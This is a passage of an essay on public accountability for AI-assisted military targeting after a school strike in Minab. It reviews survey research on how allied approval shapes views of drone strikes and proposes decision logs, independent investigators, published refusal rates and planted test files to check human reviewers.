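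So Cooper's assurance may well be true of Minab. Somebody put the building on a list, somebody presumably reviewed it, and there are no reports that a machine launched the attack by itself. But the public still doesn't know who gave the final approval, how long that person looked at the school, or whether they saw a recent photograph, so a parent in Minab would learn almost nothing from being told that a human made the decision.

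Governments can say more than this when they want to. After a missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department took responsibility and gave details in less than a month. It called that strike a "tragic mistake", and it had called the bombing of an Afghan medical facility in 2015 a "tragic incident". Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab with both. Her comparison gives good reason not to treat Minab as a new kind of failure, since American forces had hit the wrong people and places before anyone could attribute such mistakes to a chatbot.

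### When the appearance of control is enough

If the public can't check whether anyone was in control, a government might gain as much from seeming to have control as from having it. The best evidence for this comes from the experiment in *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022), by Paul Lushenko, who also ran the surveys of American officers. He recruited 555 Americans in March 2021 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay.

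Everybody read about a drone strike by "Country A" that killed a terrorist who was planning an attack, and also killed one civilian. Lushenko randomly divided the participants into five groups. One read nothing else. The other four read descriptions that differed in two ways:

- **Use.** Country A either had a few drones and used them as a battlefield tactic, or had more than any other country, kept them at bases around the world and made them a pillar of its security policy.
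- **Constraint.** Country A either let its allies approve its strikes through coalition operations, or preferred to strike without consulting anybody.

Participants rated the strike's moral legitimacy from 1 to 10 and, on a similar scale, Country A's moral responsibility for the civilian's death. Legitimacy averaged 6.2. Participants rated battlefield strikes that allies approved as the most legitimate, nearly a point above strikes without outside approval. They also rated Country A almost half a point more responsible for the death when it acted alone.

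Lushenko rightly wrote of "at least the appearance" of outside control, because participants read only that allies approved the strikes. They didn't learn whether the allies had ever refused one, or what information the allies had.

The effect was also fairly narrow. When Country A made drones central to its security policy, its strikes scored about as low with allied approval as without it. Only participants who read about battlefield use with allied approval rated the strikes significantly more legitimate than the group given no extra information did. Even they held Country A about as responsible for the civilian's death as that group did. Participants' general support for using force abroad made more difference than anything they read, adding well over a point to the legitimacy rating. The participants were younger, better educated and more often white than Americans as a whole.

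Lushenko uses the results to explain why French strikes in Africa attracted less criticism than American ones. France used drones selectively in Mali, in consultation with a UN-authorised peacekeeping mission, which matches the combination his participants rated highest. This is plausible, though the Americans in his experiment were judging an imaginary country and may have known nothing about Mali. He has since compared French and American views with a colleague, Shyam Raman, and taken part in a 2025 study of US Army chaplains.

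All this research concerns outside constraint on drones. None of it tests what people think when an operator approves a target that AI has recommended. There is good reason to expect a weaker effect in that case, because the approving officer works for the army that wants the strike, while an ally can refuse it without disobeying an order. The experiments also give participants no reason to doubt that the allies' approval is a real check. Nobody has tested how participants would react if a leak later showed that the allies had approved everything within seconds.

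People who live where drones strike may judge the strikes by their results. According to figures Lushenko cites, Barack Obama's stricter policy of 2013 cut civilian deaths from American strikes in Pakistan from about 13 a month to one or fewer. Neha Ansari interviewed 116 residents who had lived with the strikes and found that the change had improved their opinion of the strikes. One called the drone "a justice-delivering technology". The residents couldn't see anyone approve a strike in an American headquarters, but they could see whether fewer of their neighbours were dying. Lushenko warns that such interviews can't separate the effect of the policy from what people already believed. Results also become visible only after many strikes.

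### Keeping records of each decision

An army that wanted people to believe its assurances could start by recording every approval. Staff already plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging items on a screen, so software could log when an officer opened a file, which images they looked at, what the system recommended, and when they approved or refused. The log would show whether an officer had a file open for an hour or for three seconds before deciding. It couldn't show what the officer was thinking, or whether they were doing something else while the file was open, but a three-second review would be hard to defend.

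Such a log could reveal to an enemy which phones the army was tapping and how much its satellites could see, and it could expose the approving officer to revenge. These are good reasons to delay publishing the log, but weaker reasons to withhold it from inspectors with security clearances or not to keep one at all. The army could replace names with codes that only the inspectors could match to people, and release older records once the intelligence had lost its value.

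An army could also rewrite secret records after a bad strike. One solution is to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short string of characters calculated from the files. The string would reveal nothing useful about the records' contents, and using one for the whole day would hide how many strikes the army had considered. Changing even one letter of a record would produce a different string, so inspectors could later confirm that nobody had altered the records, though not that the original entries were truthful.

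Records also achieve little if nobody acts on them. The New York Times used a hidden Pentagon archive of the American air war in the Middle East to report a series of strikes that had killed civilians. In Mosul in early 2017, a warplane hit a car that the military believed was a bomb. The car was carrying Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, his wife and their two children, who were fleeing the fighting. Before a strike in Ramadi in 2015, American forces saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into an enemy position. A military review later found that the object was a child. The military had kept enough information to discover these mistakes, but none of the cases ended in a finding of wrongdoing.

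### Letting somebody else investigate

Minab illustrates the limits of both outside and military investigations. Airwars, the Associated Press and the UN mission were independent of the Pentagon but couldn't see its files. Iran also shut down the internet, kept most foreign journalists out and left nearly three dozen of the mission's requests unanswered. The Pentagon's investigators presumably had the files, but Central Command, which fights the war, commissioned their inquiry and reviewed their findings.

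Those findings reached Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, which quotes an official's explanation that the failures went back years and needed further examination. That could be true, given what the Associated Press learned about the analyst. But Crust News, citing CNN, quotes another official as saying that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". Hegseth said in late June that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported that by mid-October Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November elections.

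An investigator outside the chain of command, with a right to see the files and a deadline for publishing a summary, would avoid most of this. Many Americans also told pollsters that they would trust an independent board on AI decisions more than the military. Armies object that outsiders might leak secrets, allies might stop sharing intelligence, and an enemy would exploit any admission during a war. The last worry has some basis, since Iran named its negotiating team "Minab 168" and Amnesty International accused its authorities of using the victims' families for propaganda. But Iran did all that without an American admission, and the Pentagon's silence let the Iranian government tell the story as it liked. Delay is easier to defend for operational details, such as how the missiles were routed, than for the fact that American forces hit a school.

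An investigation also covers only the strikes that somebody has noticed, and no investigator could examine every target from the first day of the war as closely as Minab. Inspectors could pick strikes at random, as auditors do with invoices, and compare what the officer saw with what was later found there. That would reveal habits of hurried approval even where no journalist had heard of a mistake.

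### Publishing how often reviewers say no

The simplest figure an army could release is the share of nominated targets that its officers refuse. If officers had refused three out of 10,000, the public would have good reason to wonder whether they were really reviewing the targets. But analysts might have removed the bad targets earlier, so the army would need to publish refusals at each stage.

A higher refusal rate is harder to interpret. The careful reviewer in the earlier example refused 14 per cent of nominations and stopped 50 wrong strikes. Someone who refused 14 per cent at random would have the same published rate but would stop only about 14 wrong strikes. Officers who knew the public was watching the rate could also raise it by refusing targets they had never seriously considered.

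Armies would object that publishing refusal rates would help the enemy. If a detailed table showed that officers usually refuse targets near schools, fighters would know to park their launchers there. A single national figure, published months later, would reveal much less, but it would also hide a headquarters that approved every target.

A test with known answers would be more informative than the refusal rate. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray display, and an army could similarly mix files it knows to be wrong into a reviewer's ordinary work. The share the reviewer caught would directly measure how well the reviewer spots errors. A reviewer might approve a false file and somebody might then attack the target in it, so the system would have to block those files from reaching a crew. Commanders would also have good reason to keep a poor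 score secret, because an enemy could exploit it with decoys. They could give the exact score to a committee of the legislature and publish only whether the reviewers had met a standard that the committee had set in advance. The public would still have to trust the committee, but voters can remove its members.
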